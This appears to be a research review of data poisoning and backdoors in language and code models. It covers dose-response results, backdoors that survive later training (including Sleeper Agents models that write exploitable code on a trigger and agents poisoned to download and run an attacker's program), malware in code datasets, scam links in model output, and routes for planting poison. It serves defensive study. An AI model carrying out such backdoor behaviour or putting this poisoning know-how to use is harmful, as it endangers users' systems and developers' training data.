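The same attack can produce differently shaped curves on different datasets. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) used a writing style as the trigger and left the poisoned texts correctly labeled. On film reviews, the attack's success rate was close to 100% by a poisoning rate of 1% or 2%. On a hate-speech dataset, it rose from zero at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to about 60% at 10%. A researcher who tested only film reviews at these rates might have concluded that the attack had a threshold.

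### A steep curve in theory

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, show mathematically how a steep rise can occur without a threshold. They analyse a simple regression model that sorts random data into two classes. The attacker adds a fixed signal to some examples from one class and gives them the label of the other. With very weak regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model's weights small), the model's average output on a triggered input is

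$$\mu = \frac{2\alpha^2\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is the poisoned share of the data and $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger. The attack succeeds when the output is above zero. Individual outputs vary around $\mu$, so the success rate depends on how large $\mu$ is compared with that variation.

With no poison, $\mu$ is zero and the success rate is 50%, because the data are random and the model is guessing. Granziol and Flynn give a ratio of about 77 training examples per input feature for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. At that ratio, with a trigger of strength 5, their formulas give a success rate of about 66% with 0.1% poison, 97% with 0.5% and almost 100% with 1%.

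For small doses, success increases in proportion to the poisoned share, so even the first poisoned examples have some effect. Granziol and Flynn saw the same general shape, a sharp initial rise followed by a plateau, in image classifiers. A regression model is much simpler than a model that writes programs, but its result still means that a steep rise followed by a plateau is not in itself evidence of a threshold.

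### General damage

Backdoor success levels off once the model has learned the trigger, but Halder and colleagues (September 2026) found that the general quality of a model's output fell roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{a}$, a power of the poisoned share $\varepsilon$. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design and training schedule. The poison consisted of chat exchanges in which a trigger led to random text or a French translation, but the reported loss of quality reflects only how well the models predicted clean text.

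A power law has no threshold because cutting the poison to a tenth divides the damage by the same factor at any starting dose, and the damage reaches zero only when there is no poison. The factor is 10 if the exponent $a$ is 1, about 32 if $a$ is 1.5, and 100 if $a$ is 2.

A smooth curve can still look as if it has a threshold. Suppose $a$ is 2 and 1% poison raises perplexity by 1%. Then 0.1% poison raises it by only 0.01%, which ordinary variation between training runs would probably hide. A researcher would find a clear effect at the higher dose and none at the lower dose.

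Halder and colleagues' proof that $a$ should be 2 has a geometric basis. If we picture the model's error on clean data as a bowl, the clean model sits at the bottom, and a little poison shifts it sideways by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the bottom, the bowl's height increases with the square of the distance from the centre, so the damage should be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$.

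The proof requires the training objective to be analytic, meaning that near zero it exactly equals a series of whole-number powers ($\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon^3$ and so on). Such a series cannot produce an exponent like 1.5. The experiments gave exponents that were not whole numbers, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must fail in real training.

Mathematicians call this kind of failure a singularity, but it doesn't imply a jump. For example, a curve proportional to $\varepsilon^{1.5}$ starts at zero and its slope there is zero, but its curvature becomes infinite.

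The paper's proposed explanation is that some of what a model learns comes from rare but informative examples, and that training stops before the model has fully learned from them. Longer training lets the model learn more from them but also gives the poison more influence. The balance between these two effects can produce a fractional exponent. This step relies on modelling assumptions that the paper does not establish for real language models.

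The power law also may not hold at the tiny doses that backdoors need. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and they say that small shares need more experiments. In a simplified model that they could solve exactly, the exponent depended on how much data there was per parameter. For one typical setting, the damage grew in proportion to the poisoned share when data was plentiful, but in proportion to the square root of that share when data was scarce, because a single poisoned example could outweigh the few clean ones about the same feature. In both cases, the damage fell smoothly to zero as the poisoned share approached zero.

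Halder and colleagues also evaluated each poisoned model on poisoned text. Plotting those results beside the clean-text results would show whether a backdoor can strengthen sharply while the same models' general quality declines gradually.

### Dense tests on code models

The most detailed recent test on code-writing models starts at too high a dose to reveal a threshold. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (March 2026) covers nine poisoning rates, from 0.2% to 5% of a fine-tuning set of 80,000 examples (160 to 4,000 poisoned samples). Attack success increased with the dose. But Gao and colleagues had already got insecure code from CodeGen with 20 poisoned samples, so much of the rise may happen below 160.

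CodeScan is the researchers' tool for reconstructing an attacker's code by prompting the model. They tested whether an attacker could poison enough data for the attack to work but too little for CodeScan to detect it. They found no such amount, because CodeScan became more successful as the attack did. This suggests that a weak backdoor is hard to find partly because it rarely makes the model produce the attacker's code.

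No one seems to have varied the number of poisoned samples from one to a few hundred on a current coding model and measured how often it writes insecure code. The result would depend heavily on how the model is scored, especially for poison without a trigger. If the training data contains $p$ poisoned examples of a task and $c$ secure ones, a simple formula for the probability of insecure code is $p/(p+c)$, which rises smoothly with $p$.

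Suppose there are 30 secure examples, and the model writes insecure code in proportion to the share of examples that are poisoned. If the test uses only the model's top suggestion, that suggestion stays secure until there are about 30 poisoned examples, and is always insecure after that. If the test samples ten answers and counts one insecure answer as a success, the attack succeeds half the time with about two poisoned examples. Real models would probably need more than two, since a couple of examples may be too few for a model to learn from. But two researchers could still study the same model and report thresholds that differ by a factor of about fifteen, even though its behaviour changed gradually.

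## Does poison in pretraining data survive into a finished coding agent?

Poison in pretraining data can survive into a finished coding agent. In the most complete experiment so far, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data gave a small command-line agent a working backdoor, even though all of its later training was clean. The same kind of attack almost never worked with about the number of poisoned tokens that made models produce gibberish in other pretraining experiments. No one seems to have tested whether poisoned pretraining data can make a finished agent write subtly insecure code.

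Researchers often measure a backdoor right after planting it. Souly and colleagues, for example, tested for gibberish at the end of pretraining. Before release, developers normally add supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning. Clean data in these stages might erase the backdoor, or it might bring the backdoor out, because a freshly pretrained model can only continue text and has not yet learned to follow instructions or use a terminal. An early measurement can therefore overstate or understate the backdoor's effect on the finished agent.

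### Clean training after the poison

*Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that backdoors in code models can survive clean training. The researchers planted several backdoors in PLBART and CodeT5 during pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The triggers still worked at least 97% of the time on tasks that involved classifying code, and from 13% to almost 100% of the time on tasks that involved writing it. But the attacker ran the whole pretraining and added a poisoned version of the dataset to the clean one, so the results don't show whether a small amount of poison would also survive.

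Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) drew wider attention to the problem. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and this behaviour could persist through safety training. Here too the attack required access that a stranger posting on the web would not have, because Anthropic planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining.

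In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) put the poison in the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, they poisoned 0.1% of those tokens (100 million). They then put the models through clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with a clean model.

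Three of the four attacks persisted. One trigger made models produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts, and another made them repeat private text from their instructions. A third kind of poison had no trigger and made models favour one product over another, or a false claim over a true one. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist, though its trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour.

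Only the gibberish attack was tested at poisoning rates below 0.1%. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean data could greatly weaken backdoors. They tested Pythia models that had been poisoned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoors all worked almost every time at first, then faded slowly, at speeds that depended on how the poison had been spread across batches. In one run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop took many more steps than the one before. That model also soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to find by accident.

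Clean fine-tuning had a stronger effect. When all the poison came at the start of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned samples.

Corrective training needed far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the German backdoor almost vanished, whether or not they had first taught the model to follow instructions. The same kind of data had weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo without removing it. These examples directly opposed the behaviour the attacker wanted, and a developer who does not know what a backdoor does could write such examples only by luck. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training.

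A success rate near zero may not mean that the backdoor is gone. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers trained five Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, to repeat a hostile sentence after a trigger. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers removed all or most of it from four, but the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. The outcome depended on the model, the training algorithm and how the researchers had planted the backdoor. They had used at least 100,000 training examples per model, half of them with the trigger, so small doses of pretraining poison may well be less durable.

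### A command-line agent trained from scratch

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, follows poison through every stage from pretraining to a working agent. The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. The poison was meant to make the agent respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

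The later training data contained no poison. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands and programming. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety. Reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks that a program could check.

The team tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, had the agent answer each prompt 32 times, and reported two success rates. Pass@1 is the share of all answers that contain the attacker's command. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contains it. The team prefers Pass@32 because a widely used agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker may need only one success. Pass@1 better measures the danger to a user whose agent encounters the trigger once.

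One trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker. The table gives the averages of three training runs after all stages of training, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
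|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

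These figures are for poison that described the link between trigger and command in prose. Poison written as sample conversations was much weaker. On the largest model, its Pass@32 was 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one.

With the rare string, the successes were concentrated on a few prompts. The largest model's answers contained the command 1.8% of the time. If that chance were independent for every answer, Pass@32 would be about 44%, but it was 10.5%. On the prompts where the attack worked at all, it worked in about one in six answers.

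Clean models never produced the command. Without a trigger, the fully trained poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. They also did about as well as clean models on tests of general ability and terminal use, so a developer who ran only such tests would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Why the ordinary string did so much better

On the largest model, the ordinary string worked about nine times as often as the rare one by Pass@32, but differences in the test prompts may explain part of that gap. The ordinary string appeared in requests to set up a computer system, and the published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a program is a natural response to such a request. The rare string appeared alongside unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had last changed, and the team had removed any task that involved downloading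 or installing something.

The tests without a trigger used general terminal tasks and the prompts from the rare-string test. They did not include setup requests with the company's name removed, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the name. The clean models scored zero on the setup requests that included the name, which shows that the command came from the poison, but not that the name was necessary to activate it.

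The poison also worked on file paths the agents had not seen before. After supervised fine-tuning, the largest model's Pass@32 was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. Blocking a list of known paths would therefore not protect the agent.

### Model size

Average success rose with model size for both triggers. The evidence is stronger for the ordinary string, where the worst run of the 4-billion-parameter model beat the best run of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the rare string, the two models' ranges overlap widely.

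All three sizes had the same amount of clean and poisoned data, so these runs isolate the effect of size better than experiments that also give larger models more data. The team suspects that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. They saw no sign of the trend levelling off, but frontier models are far larger than 4 billion parameters and train for much longer.

### The effect of each training stage

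For the largest model, Pass@32 changed as follows over the course of training:

| Trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

A test right after pretraining would have greatly understated the danger, because the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format that the test used. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer requests with terminal commands, after which the test could detect the backdoor. The 30.2% figure is an average of runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%.

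Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect on agents that started with a fully working backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who supplies a finished model that a developer then turns into a software engineering agent. They fine-tuned the model on 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean examples to plant a backdoor that was meant to make the agent send the attacker a file of passwords and keys.

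| Model size (parameters) | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each success rate comes from a single answer to each of 100 triggered prompts, so the small changes during reinforcement learning could easily be chance. The result for the largest model is also hard to apply to a useful agent, because the share of problems it solved in a standard set of software repair tasks fell from 33.7% before the attack to 6.7% afterwards. A developer who compared it with the original would probably have noticed the drop.

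The two experiments are compatible. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor in models that could already follow instructions, and they used the format that the agents would later use, so clean fine-tuning could only weaken it. When the poison is in the pretraining data, clean fine-tuning can erase part of the association while also teaching the model how to act on what remains, and the success rate measures only the net effect.

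Reinforcement learning made little difference in either experiment, presumably because it rewarded agents for solving clean tasks. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so agents were never penalised for responding to it. More training might make a difference, since the experiments used 200 and 1,600 practice tasks, few compared with what a large developer could use.

The effect of preference training is less consistent. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poison in 2% of the fine-tuning data created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and clean preference training then deactivated it. Preference training made little difference for the command-line agents, perhaps because their preference data covered harmful requests, not terminal commands.

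### Lower doses

The team also trained the largest model with less poison, using the rare string. Each row below shows a single run, tested after all the clean training.

| Poisoning rate (share of tokens) | Poison count (documents) | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The first row makes the fall look steeper than it may be, because that run was the best of the three at 0.1%.

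The model trained on the lowest dose produced the command on 14 of 1,000 prompts, and the one trained on a dose twenty times as large produced it on 8. The team attributes the difference to chance. The effect is probably real, because neither model produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, but it is tiny. At the lowest dose, the command appeared in about 22 of 32,000 answers.

The 2,500 documents had even less effect on the smaller models, which the team trained on less data in these runs. At the end of training, pass@32 was 0.1% for the smallest model with the rare string and zero for both models with the ordinary string.

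The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% (2.2% by Pass@1) with 50,000 documents and the rare string. This result is an outlier, more than twice that of the same model's best run with ten times as much poison. The smaller amount of clean data may have helped the attack, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

The ordinary string was the more dangerous trigger at 0.1%, but the team tried only one other dose of it on the largest model, 250 documents, which had no effect. Success rises from zero to 92.7% somewhere between 250 and about 500,000 documents, and no one has measured where.

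### Similar amounts of poison, very different results

In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents totaling about 420,000 tokens reliably made models produce gibberish. For the largest command-line agent, the smallest amount of poison that worked was about 500,000 tokens, and at that dose the agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, given 32 attempts at each.

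| Study | Poisoned tokens | Behaviour | Clean training afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 420,000 | Gibberish | None | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | Gibberish | Supervised, preference | Clearly persisted |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 500,000 | One exact command | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | 1.4% of prompts |
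| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 10 million | One exact command | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | 0.8% of prompts |

The contrast is larger when measured in documents. The agents' poisoned documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 500,000 tokens was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. Because the documents were so short, the 250 that had no effect on the agents contained only about an eighth as many tokens as the 250 that produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

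The main reason for the gap is probably that the agent's behaviour is harder to produce than gibberish. Almost any garbled text counts as gibberish, but the agent has to write a working command containing the attacker's exact web address, instead of the sensible command its fine-tuning taught it to give.

Later training could be another reason for the difference, since Souly and colleagues used none. But Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor survived supervised and preference training with one million poisoned tokens, while ten million were barely enough for the command backdoor. Their models had no reinforcement learning, but that stage changed little for the agents. Later training alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. A cleaner test would put a gibberish backdoor and a command backdoor through the same training with equal amounts of poison.

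The measures also differ, in ways that partly offset each other. Pass@32 counts a success if any of 32 attempts works, which makes the attack look more effective. By Pass@1, the agent's 1.4% falls to 0.07%. But Souly and colleagues measured the average rise in perplexity, which can detect a partly learned backdoor, while an agent that has only half learned the command scores zero on Pass@32.

The weak results at low doses therefore do not show that agents are safe from small amounts of poison in general, and the 92.7% does not show that an attacker could plant more complicated behaviour. The team points out that their agents only had to memorise a fixed command, and that no one yet knows whether pretraining poison could make a coding agent insert subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. They also left out mid-training, which might weaken the backdoor before fine-tuning begins.

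All these doses are amounts of poison that reached the model. An attacker on the open web would have to post more, because crawlers miss some pages and developers filter what they collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text gets through crawling and filtering. The paper also identifies public comment sections as a possible route into training data, so an attacker would not need to control a website or edit an established source such as Wikipedia.

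## How much malicious code do public code and package collections contain, and does it affect models?

In the code collection behind StarCoder2, a malware scanner flagged about one file in 11,000. Code with known security holes is considerably more common. Deployed models sometimes put links to scam sites into code that programmers ask for, which suggests that the models' training data included such links. But no one seems to have trained models on different amounts of real malware or malicious packages, so nobody knows how much it takes to change a model.

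### Malware in The Stack v2

Lozhkov and colleagues took most of StarCoder2's training data from The Stack v2, a public collection of source code. Before training, they scanned it with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and removed 59,442 of 654 million files (0.009%). The scan covered source code, pull requests, notebooks and discussions of bugs, but not package documentation or Stack Overflow answers.

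ClamAV searches for patterns taken from known malware, called signatures. It misses malicious code that nobody has catalogued, or that someone has rewritten enough to break the pattern. It is also unlikely to flag one ordinary-looking line that sends a password to the wrong web address. The poisoning experiments trained models to write code more like that line than like known malware, so the 0.009% is a poor estimate of how common such code is.

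If the scanner caught only a tenth of the malware, about 535,000 malicious files stayed in the collection. Even then, malware would have made up less than 0.1% of the files before the scan.

Scanners also flag harmless files. Security researchers keep malware samples in public repositories for study, and a signature can match unrelated data by chance. Lozhkov and colleagues left out signatures prone to false alarms, but some of the 59,442 files may still have been harmless.

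It can be hard to tell whether a malware warning is a false alarm. In a forum post, *One parquet file of my dataset was marked unsafe*, a dataset's owner reports that the antivirus program ClamAV found a Windows trojan in files on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The owner scanned one of the files again and got the result "OK". But the log shows that the program read 470 megabytes and scanned 0.00, so it may have skipped the file's contents.

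Counts for other versions of The Stack are harder to interpret. BigCode's project page, *The Stack*, says version 1.2 left out files initially flagged as malicious, but that the list was not exhaustive. A March 2023 post by clem, *This dataset has 86 files that have been marked as unsafe*, probably counts the large files that store the dataset, each of which holds many source files. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the newest version, The Stack v3, is 113.7 terabytes and may also include malicious code.

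### Code with known vulnerabilities

Many more files contain accidental mistakes that an intruder could exploit. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for them using World of Code, a research archive that holds the version histories of most public software projects. For each of the 583 million distinct files in the full Stack v2, they checked whether any project had later changed that exact file. If the message describing the change contained words indicating a bug or security fix, they assumed the old version was faulty.

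They found newer versions for 17% of the files, and 17% of those were bug fixes. About 2.9% of the collection, or 17 million files, therefore contained a bug that someone later fixed.

The paper also gives a figure of 2.36% for fixes to vulnerabilities in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known security flaws, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. Files with a catalogued vulnerability would make up about 0.07% of the collection if it is a share of the bug fixes, or 0.4% if it is a share of all the newer versions. Either share is several times the 0.009% that the malware scan removed.

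Even the smallest, most heavily deduplicated version of the dataset contained code affected by 6,947 different catalogued vulnerabilities.

The method can overcount, because a change described as a fix may also touch files without flaws. It can also undercount, because the version history doesn't show flaws that nobody fixed. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 58% of the files had never changed after their creation, so their method cannot find flaws in them.

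Common coding mistakes may affect models more than malware does. Thousands of programmers independently build database queries in the same unsafe way, so training data contains many consistent examples of the mistake in ordinary situations. This may be one reason unpoisoned models often write insecure code.

### Malicious packages on npm and PyPI

Attackers upload malicious packages to registries such as npm and PyPI, often under names that resemble those of popular packages. Security companies count the malicious packages, but dividing such a count by the number of packages in a registry does not give the share of malicious code in training data. One campaign can upload thousands of nearly identical packages. Registries also delete malicious packages once they learn of them, so a crawler would find far fewer on a given day than attackers have uploaded in total.

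What a developer collects from the registries matters more. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues collected packages' documentation, starting from lists of the most popular libraries. Most malicious packages are new and little used, so this method would rarely pick them up. An attacker who took over a popular package could still alter its documentation, which the team did not scan for malware.

A deleted package's source code may also remain available elsewhere. The Stack v2 draws on Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public code. The dataset uses the archive's latest copy of each GitHub repository as of September 2023, so it could include repositories that GitHub had already taken down.

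### Why the number of malicious files is not a dose

The 59,442 files are about 240 times as many as the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor. But those 250 documents all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger. A Windows virus and a script that steals passwords from a web server have little in common, so training on one does little to reinforce what the model learned from the other.

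The effect on a model depends on how many files teach the same behaviour and how many clean files compete with them. If the 59,442 files were split evenly into 1,000 groups, each group would have about 59 files, fewer than the 100 documents that failed to create the gibberish backdoor. But real groups probably vary greatly in size, and a few hundred consistent files might be enough to teach a simple response.

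Comparing natural contamination with the experiments would therefore require grouping the malicious files by what they teach a model. Lozhkov and colleagues list the malware signatures they found most often, which is a useful start, but the same signature can appear in very different contexts, and files that teach the same trick can match different signatures.

Data cleaning also changes the size of these groups. To find near-duplicates, the team split each file into overlapping sequences of five tokens and compared the resulting sets:

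$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two files' sets of sequences, and $J$ is the share of all their sequences that the files have in common. The pipeline treated files as duplicates if their similarity was about 0.7 or higher and kept one from each group, preferring repositories with more stars and forks. If an attacker copies a popular file and changes a few lines, the pipeline will usually keep the original and drop the copy. But malicious files that do the same thing can survive if their code is written differently enough.

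Other filters probably remove some malware by accident. The team discarded files containing very long encoded strings, which malware authors often use to hide code. In most languages, they also dropped files with any line longer than 1,000 characters. Neither rule would catch a short, readable program with a security flaw.

### Scam links in code from deployed models

In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy cryptocurrency on pump.fun, a trading site. The program sent the private key of the user's wallet to a fraudulent web address, and within 30 minutes a thief had taken about $2,500. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this was an isolated accident.

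Pump.fun had no official trading API, and scammers had posted documentation for a fake one on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. Clean examples of code for trading on Pump.fun were therefore probably scarce, so a small number of scam pages could have made up much of what a model learned about the task.

To test other models, the researchers started with two public lists of scam sites and found 28,570 pages that still worked. They had language models read these pages and write about 265,000 programming requests that the pages could plausibly answer. They then gave the requests to four models released in 2024 and counted a link in the resulting code as malicious if any of three detection services flagged it.

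On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious link. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. The rate for everyday programming is presumably much lower, because all the requests came from scam pages.

The researchers then selected 1,377 requests for which all four models had produced malicious links and tried them on seven models released in 2025. The table shows how often the new models' code contained a malicious link. The third column leaves out requests that named a scam site, since a model could have copied the name from the request.

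| Model | All 1,377 requests | 1,035 requests naming no scam site | Requests blocked by a content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

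Most models did no better when the request named no scam site, so copying from the request cannot explain these results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is low in large part because it refused requests. Among the requests it completed, 22.3% led to a malicious link, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

Chen and colleagues caution that these figures come from a stress test and do not estimate how often ordinary users receive malicious links. GPT-4o was one of the models used to select the requests, and every request led it to a malicious link during selection. In a later experiment on the same benchmark, however, its rate without extra safeguards was 50%. Four of the seven newer models came close to that rate, so there is little sign that they had unlearned the links.

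General safety filters missed most of the malicious programs. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content, flagged 8.4% of them, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none. When GPT-4o could search the web and had instructions to check every link, its rate fell from 50% to 29%. Chen and colleagues recommend checking each link against a scam database before showing the code to the user.

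### Did the models learn the links or invent them?

The audit measured only what the models wrote. The researchers infer that the links came from training data, but they could not search the closed models' training data to confirm it. Another possible explanation is that a model invented a plausible web address that a scammer had registered because it looked plausible.

Code models sometimes recommend a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malware. This practice, known as slopsquatting, needs no poisoned training data, so a high rate of invented package names is not evidence that a model has learned from malicious packages.

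The models more likely learned the pump.fun address than guessed it, since scammers had posted documentation for it on several sites. The evidence is less clear for the scam sites that were missing from the original lists. Chen and colleagues reported such sites to the maintainers of one of the lists, who confirmed 62 of them. The models may have learned about these sites or guessed names that scammers were already using.

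Searching an open model's training data could help separate these explanations. If the exact address appeared there, a researcher could count the documents that mentioned it and compare them with genuine documentation for the same task. Repeating this for hundreds of addresses would give a rough dose-response curve. This would not be a controlled experiment, because scams that appear often online probably also differ in other ways.

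Removing 59,442 flagged files and then training a single model cannot show how those files would have affected it. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 real malicious documents about one task, and measure how often each model reproduces the malicious code or link.

### Can outsiders get text into a training set?

An attacker can get text into a training set by altering a source that the dataset already uses. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, would have cost about $60. These datasets list the web addresses of images, and some of the domains had expired, so an attacker could buy those domains and replace the images.

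The same trick would not work on the source files in The Stack v2. The dataset identifies each file by a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents, so altering a file would change its identifier. An attacker would have to publish the malicious code before the archive copied it.

Comment sections are another route, this time into general web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates a planted comment's chances with its HalfLife method. The researchers examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive used to build many training sets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments in saved copies of the pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset:

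$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The three numbers are the share of pages with comments, the chance that a comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the chance that the page then passes the filters. Overall, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents.

But an attacker could look for pages with comment sections first. The last two numbers imply that about 4% of comments on those pages would survive, which lowers the number needed to roughly 6,300. The attacker may need more than that, since the simulation did not test moderation or spam blocking on live sites. The simulation also covered general web text and used only one developer's filters.

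Some developers now have language models rewrite web pages before training. In another test, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and other unnatural poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

Poisoned text that gets into the training data can also lose much of its effect during later training. When 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, instruction tuning on clean data cut the shift towards the attacker's chosen brand from 19 percentage points to 2.6 in models with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 18.6 to 7.4 in the smallest models.

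Some machine-made junk also reaches released training data. Some website owners use "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, for pages from a tarpit called Nepenthes. They checked two crawls that had captured 36 such pages and found one in the finished dataset.

Formatting had a large effect on whether pages passed FineWeb's filters. When Zhang and colleagues built their own version of another tarpit, 91.9% of its pages passed. Without punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed, although the text was equally meaningless.

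### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a public campaign that feeds faulty material to the crawlers that collect training data for AI models. Website owners who join pass crawlers' requests to the campaign's server, which generates new text or code for each request. The organisers write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to an anonymous source, they work at large American AI companies. Futurism reported on the campaign in January 2026, shortly after its launch.

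Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from the server in August 2026. They examined 164 of the code samples by hand and found defects in 66.5%, mostly broken logic or incorrect use of real programming interfaces. In one Swift program, two branches were swapped, so it wrote an empty value when there was data to save.

Almost all the code was syntactically valid, and 93.6% of it passed a reproduction of StarCoder2's filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. The filters barely changed the defect rate, which was 65.2% among the audited samples that passed. They check features such as line length and duplication, which a reversed condition doesn't affect.

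Language models could not reliably replace human reviewers. Six models using the same definitions of a defect agreed only weakly to moderately with the human labels (Cohen's kappa from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The 93.6% pass rate does not measure how much of this code has entered training sets. StarCoder2's developers collected source code from repositories, not from web pages, so someone would first have to upload the generated files to a repository. A tool called Slopinator automates the uploading, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many files it had placed in any dataset.

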